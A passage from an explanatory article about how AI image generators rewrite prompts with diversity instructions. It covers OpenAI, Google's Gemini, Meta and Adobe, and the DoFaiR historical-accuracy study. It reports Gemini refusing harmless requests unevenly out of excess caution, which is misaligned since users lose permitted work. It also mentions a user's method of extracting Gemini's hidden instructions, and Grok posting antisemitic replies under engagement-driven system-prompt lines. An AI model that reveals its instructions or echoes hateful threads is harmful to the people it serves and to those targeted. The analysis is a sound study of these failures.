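| People classified as Black | 0% | 19% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |

GPT-4o's pictures were more varied on each of these measures, though the share of East Asian people fell from 7% to 2%. Gender variety improved modestly, and for 54% of the prompts, all 20 people had the same gender.

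OpenAI also reported Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly results are spread across categories. With two genders, where $p$ is the share of men, it is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This measure is 0 if everyone has the same gender and 1 for an even split. If every prompt had matched DALL-E 3's overall mix of 86% men, the result would have been about 0.58. OpenAI reported 0.17 for DALL-E 3, and GPT-4o reached 0.27. The likely explanation is that OpenAI averaged the figure over prompts, many of which produced almost entirely men or almost entirely women. The overall mix can therefore look more balanced than the pictures any one user gets.

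DALL-E 3's results are surprising because OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT in 2023 to describe more diverse people, yet this test found no Black people in the single-person pictures and only 3% in pictures of groups. A language model probably rewrote the requests, since OpenAI ran DALL-E 3 through a tool call, in which a language model passes the request to the image generator. That model may no longer have had the 2023 directive, or OpenAI may have run the test without ChatGPT's full system prompt. DALL-E 3 may also have ignored some of the added words, but that alone is unlikely to explain the complete absence of Black people from the single-person pictures. This test also produced mostly men, whereas the early trial had produced mostly women, perhaps because the trial users asked for different things.

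For GPT-4o, OpenAI planned to improve the model by training it further with better methods and more diverse examples. It did not propose a new instruction for rewriting prompts. OpenAI also hoped that underspecified requests would eventually produce images of people suited to the user's location, replacing a single worldwide default with many local ones.

The addendum also reports a check for over-correction. OpenAI used prompts whose subjects it considered demographically uniform, such as "the founding fathers", and found that the people matched its expectations in 92% of DALL-E 3's pictures and 97% of GPT-4o's. OpenAI also ended its general block on pictures of adult public figures, which had been one of the main reasons for replacing names.

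The system cards for OpenAI's 2026 models report no tests of demographic diversity. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, dated 21 April, describes a kind of rewriting meant to prevent forbidden images. OpenAI trained the model in thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones. On prompts designed to break the rules, 6.7% of the images from thinking mode violated OpenAI's policies before filtering, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, published on 8 September, reports results for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm.

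OpenAI may still give its rewriters diversity instructions without describing them. If it does, they had little effect on the pictures of unspecified people that Balestrio collected from GPT Image 1.5. The software classed the people in nearly all of these pictures as white. The test is inconclusive, because a program can send its prompt directly to the image model without going through a rewriter.

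DALL-E 3 is no longer available. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* scheduled the removal of DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 from the API for 12 May 2026, and Notebookcheck later confirmed the removal. OpenAI set 30 August as the retirement date for the version that remained in ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*.

OpenAI's newer models give developers some control over the rewriter. When Urman and colleagues audited GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026, they could choose the language model that revised their prompts separately from the image model. They chose GPT-5.4-nano for budget reasons and placed "Generate an image of this:" before each prompt. DALL-E 3's rewriter had always returned English, but GPT-5.4-nano left 52.6% of its revised prompts in other languages. The audit therefore tested only one pairing of rewriter and image model, and its results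 may not match what ChatGPT's users received from GPT-Image-1.5.

Researchers will soon be unable to repeat it with the same models. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-Image-1.5 for shutdown on 1 December 2026 and GPT-5.4-nano for 1 April 2027.

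## Why a blanket instruction overrides context, as in Gemini in 2024

In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. The generator ran on a model called Imagen 2 and could draw people. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that on 21 February users began pointing out that Gemini drew the American Founding Fathers as people of colour. Other users had received female popes and Black men in Nazi uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from drawing people the next day.

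Gemini returned kings "with unlikely nationalities" even when asked to "Paint me a historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king", according to Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024).

Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, explained what went wrong on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people for requests such as football players or someone walking a dog. Google also wanted accurate pictures when a user specified a type of person, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", or a historical or cultural setting. Raghavan blamed two problems. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, so it refused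 harmless requests.

Besides putting the wrong people in pictures, Gemini refused some requests entirely, and its refusals were uneven. According to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, Gemini would create a "glamour shot" of a Chinese, Jewish or South African couple but not of a white one. General caution about race should have affected all four requests, and Raghavan did not explain the difference. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* attributes the refusals to the same rewriting that produced the racially diverse soldiers, but it doesn't explain how rewriting would lead to a refusal.

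### Evidence of a hidden instruction

Raghavan wrote about "tuning" and never mentioned an instruction. Developers use "tuning" to mean both further training and rewording a system prompt, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 3. The evidence that Gemini added words to prompts comes mostly from people outside Google.

For Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024), a journalist asked ImageFX, another Google tool, for people from medieval England. ImageFX also used Imagen 2 but did not send requests through Gemini, and it drew the people in line with the historical record. This suggests that the fault lay in what Gemini added and not in Imagen 2. But the article does not give the number of pictures, and ImageFX may have processed prompts in its own way. The test also cannot show whether the added words came from an instruction or from a rewriter that Google had trained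 to add them.

About two weeks before the outcry, Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, shared a way to make Gemini reveal its image instructions. McKay's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that Gostev saw Gemini explicitly add different ethnicities when it modified a request. His account is more credible because it came before the strange pictures had given people a theory to confirm. During the outcry, someone on X persuaded Gemini to describe its process, and Ars Technica considered the description consistent with how system prompts work. However, language models can invent instructions when asked for them, and Google confirmed neither account.

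Another clue came from a user who had not asked about instructions. Know Your Meme, a website about internet culture, describes a screenshot in which the user asked for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. Gemini declined, but offered a written description with "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", though the user had mentioned none. This is only one screenshot, but the most likely explanation is that Google's software had added those words to the request and Gemini treated them as the user's.

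Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear* is the most detailed account and the hardest to check. It relies on unnamed employees and appeared in Pirate Wires, an outlet openly hostile to Google's diversity policies. Solana reported that Gemini sent image requests to a smaller language model used only to rewrite them, and that Google had trained this rewriter on examples from another language model, which followed a several-page "preamble" about diversity. The rewriter might turn "show me an auto mechanic" into separate descriptions of an Asian mechanic, an African American woman holding a wrench and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat.

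If Solana is right, Google's "tuning" and the hidden instruction were parts of the same process, in which Google wrote an instruction, used it to generate examples, and trained the rewriter to imitate them. This could help explain why the errors were so persistent. A small model trained this way would learn to add ethnic terms to descriptions of people, but it would learn when to leave them out only if some of the examples did so.

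Google certainly varied the people in Gemini's images on purpose. Jack Krawczyk, a senior director for Gemini, wrote during the outcry that Google would "continue to do this for open ended prompts". Gemini very likely did it by adding words to prompts, because Gostev's extraction, the Fairchild reply and the ImageFX comparison all support this. It is much less certain how the instruction was worded and whether there was a separate rewriter.

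It is also unclear whether Google knew about the problem before launch. Solana's sources claimed that the team had received warnings about "overdiversification". Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, thought Google most likely had not anticipated the result, but he was judging from outside. Raghavan said only that Google had not intended it.

### Similar errors at Meta and Adobe

On 1 March 2024, Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) reported similar pictures from Imagine, Meta's image generator for Instagram and Facebook messages. A request for a group of popes returned Black popes, and many pictures of the Founding Fathers showed a diverse group. "A group of people in American colonial times" produced a group of Asian women, and "Professional American football players" produced only women.

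Three days later, PetaPixel's *Meta’s AI Image Generator Accused of Making ‘Woke’ Pictures Like Google* (2024) reported that the same prompts gave less inaccurate results. Meta may have changed the system over the weekend, but the difference could also be due to chance.

Adobe's Firefly made the same mistakes. For *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, Albergotti (2024) asked Firefly for pictures similar to those that had caused trouble for Google. It drew Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black Vikings, and Black men and women at the constitutional convention of 1787. Adobe had trained Firefly on licensed stock pictures, openly licensed work and material in the public domain, so the errors did not depend on one company's training data.

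The errors also did not depend on one company's politics. Adobe is a more traditional company than Google, with little history of employee activism, yet its product drew the same kinds of people in the same wrong places. That supports Albergotti's view that the problem is mainly technical, though he also quotes the analyst Ben Thompson, who blamed Google's culture for Gemini's mistakes. Culture may still explain why Google wanted varied pictures or why nobody stopped the launch. Albergotti's test and the one Axios reported used only a few prompts, many already known to cause trouble, so they show that the error was not unique to Google, but they don't show how often it occurred.

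Adobe told Albergotti that Firefly "isn't meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events" and called the pictures "inadvertently off base". It said it could fix such problems by retraining or adjusting filters. Some customers had complained much earlier. In May 2023, one who was making a comic with an elderly white man as a character complained that Firefly kept returning one Black, one Hispanic, one Asian and one white version.

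### How Google restored pictures of people

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an industry conference in late February that the feature was well-intended but that Google had applied it "too bluntly". According to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024), he hoped to relaunch it within a "couple of weeks". TechCentral.ie's *Google updates AI image generation tools after ‘inaccuracy’ incident* (2024) reported the return six months later, on 29 August, with pictures of people available only to paying subscribers.

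Google had replaced Imagen 2 with Imagen 3 and started with requests in English. In *New in Gemini*, Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, clearer product principles and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Google still did not support pictures of children or photorealistic pictures of identifiable people.

Google did not say whether it had removed the diversity instruction, added exceptions or trained the rewriter differently, and the announcement gave no test results. Because Google changed the image model at the same time, outsiders could not tell which change had helped. If a diversity instruction was still active when Balestrio tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, it had little effect on race, since nearly all the generated faces were white.

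### Five decisions in one directive

Before a rewriter can follow an instruction such as "show a range of people", someone has to decide at least five things: which requests trigger it, whom it covers, what is exempt, which distribution it aims for, and whether the variety must appear within each picture or across many. The rewriter has to settle any of these that the developer leaves open.

OpenAI's rule for DALL-E 2 applied when a prompt didn't specify race or gender, so it would have covered "a 1943 German soldier" as well as "a firefighter". Narrowing the rule creates gaps, because a directive that applied only to occupations would do nothing for "a human being".

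A layer may also vary people whom the user has already described. Albergotti asked Firefly for a comic-book character of an old white man. One of the four pictures showed an old white man, but the others showed a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. Under the design McKay describes, this should not have happened, because an ethnicity in the prompt overrides Adobe's default. As recently as March 2026, a customer complained on Adobe's forum about receiving Indian people after asking for a young white couple (Jonas36332540k23q, 2026, *I can't get white people*). An Adobe community manager replied that it looked like "a prompt limitation". A single complaint can't show whether a directive was responsible, because image models also ignore words in prompts that haven't been rewritten.

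The people in one picture may need different treatment. The prompt "George Washington speaking to a crowd in present-day Chicago" determines what Washington looks like but leaves the crowd open. An instruction that covers everyone would change Washington too, and one that covers only the main figure would change him and leave the crowd alone. One person's attributes may also need different treatment. The Catholic Church allows only men to become pope, but a future pope could come from any ethnic group, so an instruction that always varies gender and ethnicity together doesn't suit a request for an imagined future pope.

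Exemptions are meant to prevent such errors. Ars Technica suggested that Google could leave diversity out when a prompt involves a historical subject. That would have corrected the medieval kings but not Meta's football players, who belong to a present-day profession. A historical exemption can also be too broad. Some historical crowds were racially mixed, and if the layer added no diversity instruction to any prompt for a historical crowd, the image model's defaults could make them uniformly white.

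Developers also disagree about which distribution of people to aim for. Krawczyk said that Google wanted its pictures to "reflect our global user base". OpenAI said it wanted DALL-E 2's images to reflect the world's population, and one extracted version of DALL-E 3's instructions made every descent equally likely. Adobe, according to McKay, used the location in a user's profile and aimed for the ethnicities common in that region. Each approach would produce a different mix of firefighters. Adobe's may suit a shop in Kentucky that advertises to local customers, but if the owner asks for a street market in Lagos, the prompt's location has to override the profile's. None of these distributions suits a picture of the convention of 1787, because historians know who attended.

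Finally, variety can appear within each picture or across a set. Solana's example of the car mechanic works across a set, since each description has one mechanic, who differs from the others. This suits someone who wants to choose among options, but not someone making a comic. In group pictures, the two approaches cause different mistakes. Requiring variety within each picture produces a mixed group of Founding Fathers. Choosing one ethnicity and gender for a whole picture could produce a group of colonial Americans who are all Asian women, as Imagine did. That method might give a balanced total across hundreds of pictures, but a user who receives only one would not see the balance. Meta did not explain its method, so this is only one possible cause of Imagine's picture.

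### What an even draw does to a historical group

Suppose a layer picks each person's ethnic group at random, with equal odds, from seven groups, one of which is white. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any company's system. If a user asks for one member of a historical body whose members were all white, the layer picks the wrong group 6 times in 7, or about 86% of the time.

Larger groups do much worse, because every person has to be right. If the layer chooses the correct ethnic group with probability $q$, independently for each person, the chance that a picture of $n$ people is entirely right is

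$$P = q^n$$

With an even draw, $q$ is $\tfrac{1}{7}$, so the probability that all four people in a picture are right is $(\tfrac{1}{7})^4$, or 1 in 2,401. The table shows how this changes if the layer chooses correctly more often.

| Chance of choosing correctly for each person | One person | Group of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7 | 14.3% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 50% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 65.6% |
| 99% | 99% | 96.1% |

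A layer that is right about each person 90% of the time still gets at least one person wrong in about a third of pictures of four people. At 99%, about a third of pictures of all 39 signers of the United States Constitution would still contain at least one error. An instruction that usually respects context can therefore fail often on the kind of group that caused trouble for Gemini.

The same draw for "a firefighter" would not make any single picture factually wrong, because people of all seven groups work as firefighters. Only the proportions over many pictures could be wrong, since each group would make up about a seventh of the firefighters, which may not match any real fire service. The layer does the same thing in both cases, and whether it causes a mistake depends on the request.

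Services that return several pictures give the user more chances of getting an accurate one. If a service makes four separate pictures of a single historical figure and chooses the group shown in each at random from seven equally likely options, the chance that all four are wrong is $(\tfrac{6}{7})^4$, or about 54%. If the four pictures must show four different groups, at least three will be wrong. When the same requirement applies to four people within one picture who should all belong to the same group, that picture cannot be entirely right.

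Real rewriters do not choose evenly, and they may describe everyone in a group the same way, so their error rates could differ greatly from these. Researchers have since measured such errors with a benchmark of historical groups.

### A rule and its purpose

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's account of rules for people also fits diversity directives well. A legislature that sets the minimum driving age at sixteen wants responsible drivers, but responsibility is hard to check, so the legislature uses age as a substitute. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) calls such a rule over-inclusive because it excludes some fifteen-year-olds who would drive responsibly, and under-inclusive because it admits older people who drive badly. A "No dogs allowed" sign in a restaurant excludes a well-behaved guide dog but does not cover bears or pigs.

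Google wanted to serve users from all over the world and avoid the stereotypes of earlier image models. If its directive applied to any request for people, it depended only on whether people would appear in the image, and not on whether the request left their appearance open, which is harder to judge. It therefore covered requests it should have excluded, such as those for the Founding Fathers. It also missed other stereotypes, such as those in DALL-E 2's pictures of houses.

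An instruction that applies to too many cases can work against its own purpose. The Verge, quoted in Ars Technica, wrote that some of Gemini's pictures "were essentially erasing the history of race and gender discrimination." For example, a picture of Black women helping to write the Constitution suggests that the convention was open to them.

Nearly every rule that replaces a judgment with a simpler test will get some cases wrong. In a review of Schauer's book on the subject, Judith Wagner DeCew explains that he thinks over- and under-inclusive rules "are not defective", though exceptions raise the question of whether to revise them.

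For Schauer, whether something is a rule depends on how people treat it. If a restaurant's staff admit the guide dog because it won't bother anyone, they are treating the sign as a rule of thumb, a guess about which animals cause trouble. If they turn the dog away just because of the sign, they are treating it as a rule in the full sense. Schauer calls this entrenchment, meaning the generalisation gives people a reason to act even when following it doesn't serve its purpose.

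The wording of a directive does not completely determine how a language model applies it when rewriting image requests. One rewriter could read "show a range of people" as a rule of thumb and ignore it for the Founding Fathers, while another applies it every time. Emphatic wording, such as "ALL images with people" in DALL-E 3's extracted instructions, probably makes a rewriter more likely to apply the directive every time. Training a rewriter on examples without exceptions should have a similar effect.

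Schauer also describes a middle position called rule-sensitive particularism. The decision-maker judges each case individually but also considers the value of having a rule. A rewriter following this approach would vary the people in images by default and need a good reason not to. Schauer stresses that these positions are points on a continuum, so a developer can make a directive somewhat less rigid without leaving every decision to the rewriter.

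### The case for rules and the limits of exceptions

A blanket directive is simple to apply, because the rewriter does not have to work out the racial make-up of an eighteenth-century assembly before describing it. It is also predictable and easy to check. Developers can run a thousand prompts for people at work and count how often the revised prompts specify different ethnicities. If the instruction were "show people who suit the request", someone would have to judge each picture.

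Schauer illustrates the difference with a police officer. An officer who tickets everyone driving faster than 55 miles per hour only has to determine each driver's speed. If the instruction is to "ensure safe driving", the officer also has to decide what safe driving means in each case.

Schauer thinks the usual arguments for rules, that they provide certainty and predictability, are overstated, and puts more weight on how rules allocate power. In an image service, a blanket directive leaves the decision with the developer, while a flexible one gives much of it to the rewriter. This is a serious argument for blanket directives, because the rewriter has learned stereotypes too. If it is instructed to vary people "where appropriate", it may leave a group of surgeons all male, and the directive would then fail in the cases it was written for.

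The balance depends on how often each kind of mistake occurs and how much harm it does. Requests for historical groups are probably a small share of all image requests, so a blanket directive could produce few errors overall. But people notice those errors immediately and share them, whereas pictures of surgeons that show a slightly narrow range of people attract little attention. Google suspended the feature for six months over pictures that may have made up a small fraction of its output.

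Adding exceptions can reduce the errors, but each exception is another rule that fits some prompts badly. An exemption for prompts with a past date would cover the German soldier of 1943 but miss "a Viking". A list of names for historical groups could cover the Viking, but a list that includes "Founding Fathers" may not match "delegates signing a constitution in Philadelphia". A longer list of exceptions is also harder to test, because a prompt can meet several conditions at once.

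Meta's blocked words show how easily a list can stop legitimate requests and miss the ones it targets. According to Axios, Imagine in Instagram refused prompts with certain words, including "Nazi" and "slave". Blocking these words avoids some offensive pictures, but it also prevents a teacher from illustrating a lesson on slavery. It would not catch "a 1943 German soldier", which contains neither word. Imagine also did not respond to "pope", but it drew a group of popes.

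A developer also cannot foresee every case. Schauer notes that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may fail in circumstances its writers could not have imagined. Users of image generators constantly create such circumstances, since many ask for scenes that nobody has drawn before.

Another approach is to let someone set the rule aside. In *Problems with Rules*, Sunstein (1995) suggests allowing officials and private citizens to "soften the hard edges of rules". An image service could similarly let the rewriter skip the directive or let the user overrule it. Raghavan accepted the second option when he wrote that a request for a white veterinarian should produce one. But users have to notice the problem before they can overrule the directive, and a child who asks Gemini what a medieval king looked like may not notice it.

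Letting the rewriter skip a directive is also a smaller step than letting it write its own. Schauer observes that admitting a guide dog despite a "no dogs" sign seems to assert less authority than extending the ban to bears. A clause such as "unless the request implies otherwise" only lets the rewriter skip directives, and developers can check how often it does. The clause still depends on the rewriter's judgment, which takes work to get right. Dave Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that Google's problem was "solvable" but would be "a lot of work", which he suspected the team had lacked the resources to do properly in the time available.

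### Grok's instructions in July 2025

If the problem comes from writing one instruction for every case, it should also affect systems that produce only text. On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on the social network X, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". This case is a useful test because xAI published an account of which instructions had caused the failure.

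Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated the code that prepared text for Grok and accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which remained active for 16 hours. xAI ran "multiple ablations", removing parts of a system to see which ones cause an effect, and blamed three lines.

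One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two, which contained no political opinion, were instructions for Grok to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response, and to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" (quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI said these lines led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

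Grok's instruction to match a post's tone was too broad in the same way as Google's directive. It was presumably meant to make replies feel natural, and for most posts it would, since a joke usually deserves a light answer. But it made no exception for hateful posts, where a reply in the same tone is also hateful. Grok's other instructions may have asked for responsible answers, but a general statement of values did not reliably override a specific instruction about how to write the next reply.

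Google's directive for Gemini failed because it ignored context, whereas this line explicitly told Grok to follow it. Telling a model to "consider the context" is therefore not enough, because the instruction also has to make clear what the context should change. For example, a reply should match the thread's language without adopting its prejudices.

xAI's account has weaknesses. The company had an interest in blaming old code, and mirroring other users' posts does not explain everything that happened. Engadget notes that some of Grok's Nazi references came without any prompting. The line about offending people might account for those, but xAI did not show that it did.

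xAI had also changed other instructions at around the same time. Fortune (2025) reported that users had noticed a shift to the right in Grok's answers, which Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, attributed to a change in its system prompt. *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* points out that the lines xAI blamed were separate from instructions added a day earlier. Both sets may have contributed. The ablations could have separated their effects, but xAI's statement named only the lines it held responsible and gave no figures for how Grok behaved without them.

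## What diversity instructions do to historical accuracy

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, by Wan, Wu and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, appears to be the first study to measure how much a diversity instruction reduces accuracy across historical subjects in general. The pictures that led Google to stop Gemini from drawing people were not enough to measure this. The researchers asked two image models for pictures of historical groups, with and without a phrase asking for diversity, and compared the people in the pictures with the people who had really been there. They could not test Gemini because Google was still blocking it from drawing people.

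Wan and colleagues use "demographic factuality" to mean how closely the people shown match the real make-up of the group requested. The "factuality tax" is the accuracy lost when someone adds a diversity phrase to the request.

### 756 records of historical groups

DoFaiR is a benchmark with 600 records about race and 156 about gender. Each record names an event and a group that took part in it, then lists every race or gender in the group and identifies the most common one.

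To build DoFaiR, the researchers asked GPT-4o for famous events from 11 periods between 1700 and 2024 on six continents, specifying each time which race or gender should be in the majority. This produced 7,741 candidates, too many to test, so they took a sample balanced by continent. DoFaiR therefore covers the world much more evenly than users' requests probably do. White people were the most common group, or one of the most common, in 272 of the 600 race records.

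GPT-4o also made the labels. For each record, it wrote search queries to check, for example, whether white officials were present at the founding of the People's Republic of China. A program collected matching passages from Wikipedia. GPT-4o then used them to identify the races or genders present, citing supporting text for each answer. The researchers discarded answers without a citation.

Two student volunteers then checked 130 of the records and judged about 93% of the labels correct. They started from GPT-4o's answers and sources instead of labelling the records from scratch, so they could easily have missed a group that the Wikipedia passages left out. The published counts also contain an error, with men listed in 158 gender records when there are only 156. Wrong labels lower the score of an accurate picture with or without the diversity phrase, so they matter less when comparing the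 two.

### How the study scored a picture

The basic prompt was a request for an image "depicting faces of the representative people among" a group at an event. A program called FairFace then found the faces in the image and classified each by race, using seven groups, and by gender, using two.

Suppose the request is for the delegates to the American constitutional convention of 1787, who were all white, and the picture has six faces. FairFace classes three as white, one as Black, one as East Asian and one as Latino. The main accuracy measure counts how many of the seven racial groups the picture handles correctly, either by including a group that was there or by leaving out one that was not. White people are correctly present, and Indian, Southeast Asian and Middle Eastern people are correctly absent, so the score is

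$$\frac{1 + 3}{7} \approx 57\%$$

DoFaiR has four metrics, and the same picture does very differently on them.

| Metric | What it measures | Score for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant accuracy | Whether the most common group is the right one | 100% |
| Involved accuracy | Whether each group is correctly present or absent | 57% |
| Involved F1 | The same, with present and absent groups scored separately | 53% |
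| Excess diversity | Groups in the picture minus groups in history, divided by seven | 43% |

The ideal score is zero for excess diversity and 100% for the other three measures. The published formula for involved F1 adds two scores that can each reach 1, so the table reports their average.

FairFace classifies people only by how their faces look, while Wikipedia's account of who took part in an event concerns ancestry and identity, which faces may not reveal. FairFace also makes mistakes, and the more people a picture shows, the more likely it is that at least one is mislabeled. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) ran FairFace and another classifier, DeepFace, on 5,000 generated images and found that they agreed on race about 91% of the time. If FairFace mislabels one face in ten, an accurate picture of eight people from the same racial group has a 57% chance of getting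 at least one wrong label, since $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$. Each new label counts as an extra group, so some of the excess diversity in DoFaiR's results probably comes from the classifier.

Involved accuracy can also give a high score to a model that ignores the request. Suppose an image model drew only white people, whatever the prompt. It would be right about white people in the 383 race records where they were present, and right about each other group wherever that group was absent. From the published counts, that comes to 3,013 correct judgements out of 4,200, or 71.7%, which is higher than DALL-E 3 scored under any condition in the study. Excess diversity would reveal the problem, because the model's pictures would contain too few groups and score about −18%. The two metrics therefore have to be read together, and involved accuracy is better for comparing prompts than for judging a model's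 overall accuracy.

### What the two phrases changed

The researchers took two diversity phrases from earlier work and tried both on DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, with matching versions for gender. One was "from diverse racial groups". The other was a statement that "all individuals" could belong to the group "irrespective of their skin color or races". This was much like the wording that had made every lawyer darker-skinned in the 2023 pilot study by Fraser and colleagues.

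On race, DALL-E 3's involved accuracy with the plain prompt was 64.90%. The "irrespective" phrase lowered it to 56.39%, and "from diverse racial groups" lowered it to 56.63%. Excess diversity rose from 18.98% to 31.01% with the first phrase and to 28.44% with the second. The "irrespective" phrase thus raised the number of extra racial groups in a typical picture from about 1.3 to about 2.2. It also lowered accuracy on the most common group from 77.38% to 72.15%.

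A fall in accuracy of 8.5 percentage points across 600 records is almost certainly too large to be chance. But most of the measured error was present without the diversity phrase. DALL-E 3 got roughly 2.5 of the seven groups wrong per picture without it and about 3.1 with it.

The diversity phrases made only some pictures less accurate. DALL-E 3 drew a wider range of racial groups in 54.7% of the race cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all race cases. Many of the historical groups were racially mixed, with an average of 2.3 racial groups per record, so some of the added people belonged there.

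Stable Diffusion lost less accuracy than DALL-E 3. Its involved accuracy on race fell from about 64% to 61% with the "irrespective" phrase and 59% with the other. This may be because a language model rewrites prompts before they reach DALL-E 3, and can turn a vague phrase about skin colour into a list of people with specific ethnicities. Stable Diffusion receives only the phrase. But the two image models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show whether the rewriting is the cause.

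DALL-E 3 began with much better scores on gender. With the "irrespective" phrase, its involved accuracy fell from 78.36% to 69.72% and its excess diversity rose from 5.22% to 21.13%. The test has only two genders, so a picture that includes one too many scores 50% on excess diversity. The rise is therefore equivalent to going from about 10 such pictures in every 100 to about 42.

The gender results probably contain an error. For "from diverse gender groups", the published scores for Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3 are identical to two decimal places on all four metrics, most likely because someone copied one row over the other. DALL-E 3's results for the "irrespective" phrase also support the general finding for that model, so that finding does not depend on the suspect row.

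### Where the headline percentages come from

Wan and colleagues summarise their results with two averages. Diversity phrases increased the divergence from real diversity levels by 181.66% and reduced accuracy by 11.03%. Neither number is a change in percentage points. The larger one is the average of four relative increases in DALL-E 3's excess diversity, two for race and two for gender:

$$\frac{49.8 + 63.4 + 308.6 + 304.8}{4} \approx 181.7$$

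The two gender figures account for most of this average. They are large mainly because DALL-E 3 started with so little excess gender diversity that even a moderate rise is a big percentage. One of them, 308.6%, also comes from the row that may be a copying error. Without that figure, the average would be about 139%. Excess racial diversity rose by about half to two-thirds.

The same calculation for involved accuracy gives a relative fall of 11.35%, not the published 11.03%, which matches only one of the four comparisons, gender with the "irrespective" phrase. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion. Because 11.03% is a relative fall, it means a drop of about eight points on a scale of 100.

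### Adding facts to the prompt

The researchers then tried to recover the lost accuracy without removing the diversity phrase. In each method, they added text written by a language model to the prompt before sending it to DALL-E 3. They could not use these methods on Stable Diffusion because the longer prompts distorted its pictures so badly that faces were hard to detect with FairFace.

One method was simply to ask the language model to think step by step. Another was to ask it to state, from its own knowledge, what the group's racial or gender make-up had been, then turn the answer into an instruction for the image model. The last was to give the language model passages from Wikipedia and ask for an instruction based on them. The table gives involved accuracy for DALL-E 3.

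| Prompt | Race, "irrespective" | Race, "diverse" | Gender, "irrespective" | Gender, "diverse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity phrase | 64.90% | 64.90% | 78.36% | 78.36% |
| Phrase alone | 56.39% | 56.63% | 69.72% | 71.68% |
| Phrase and step-by-step reasoning | 62.92% | 64.81% | 71.83% | 70.00% |
| Phrase and recalled facts | 60.89% | 66.09% | 78.08% | 80.22% |
| Phrase and Wikipedia facts | 69.46% | 68.55% | 79.25% | 77.50% |

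Wikipedia facts worked best on race. With either phrase, they raised accuracy above that of the plain prompt and reduced excess diversity to about 14% or 15%, compared with 18.98% when the prompt didn't ask for diversity. Recalled facts were less reliable, doing better than step-by-step reasoning with one phrase and worse with the other.

Step-by-step reasoning recovered most of the loss on race but did little for gender. With "from diverse gender groups", it lowered involved accuracy slightly. With the "irrespective" phrase, it raised involved accuracy by about two points. Excess diversity rose a little both times. With only 156 gender records, changes this small could be due to chance. Reasoning made DALL-E 3 better at choosing the most common gender, so its remaining mistakes were mainly adding people who should not have been in the picture. Wan and colleagues report that the language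 model could correctly work out that only men had taken part in an event and then plan how to change that to satisfy the diversity phrase.

The Wikipedia method succeeded partly because the same process found the passages for both the labels and the correction. If Wikipedia left out a group, the label and the corrected prompt would both leave it out, and the picture would score as accurate. A fairer test would take its labels from historians or from sources that the correction had not used. The result still shows that DALL-E 3 could follow a factual instruction given alongside a request for diversity.

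### Whether the plain prompt was really plain

DoFaiR treats the images DALL-E 3 made from the basic prompt as a baseline with no diversity instruction. That is probably wrong, because the researchers used OpenAI's API with its default settings, and the API rewrote prompts.

Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, looked at the text the API returned and found that the API had revised every prompt. It turned "A Doctor" into a description of a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic. When they added a sentence telling the system not to modify the prompt in any way, it described a Middle Eastern man in his forties.

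If the same thing happened to the DoFaiR prompts, the study measured the effect of adding a user's diversity phrase on top of OpenAI's own directive. Diversity instructions could therefore reduce accuracy by more than the published difference. How much more depends on how often OpenAI's rewriter changed historical groups on its own, and the study doesn't report the revised prompts. Stable Diffusion had no such rewriter and scored about the same as DALL-E 3 on race with the plain prompt, so there is no clear sign that the rewriter greatly reduced accuracy. But DALL-E 3 was a newer and more capable model, and might have scored higher without the rewriting.

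### Overshoot in pictures of people at work

Hammad and Sowah studied a different kind of inaccuracy, in which the people in a set of pictures differ from the people who do the job today. They used DALL-E 3, Meta's Emu and two versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 50 images for each of 30 prompts, nearly all occupations, and classified each person's gender by hand. DALL-E 3 drew more women than men for 28 of the 30 prompts.

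| Prompt | Women in DALL-E 3's pictures | Women in the comparison figure |
|---|---|---|
| A scientist | 76% | 30% |
| An AI researcher | 65% | 26% |
| A pilot | 73% | 5.8% |
| An astronaut | 83% | 16.9% |

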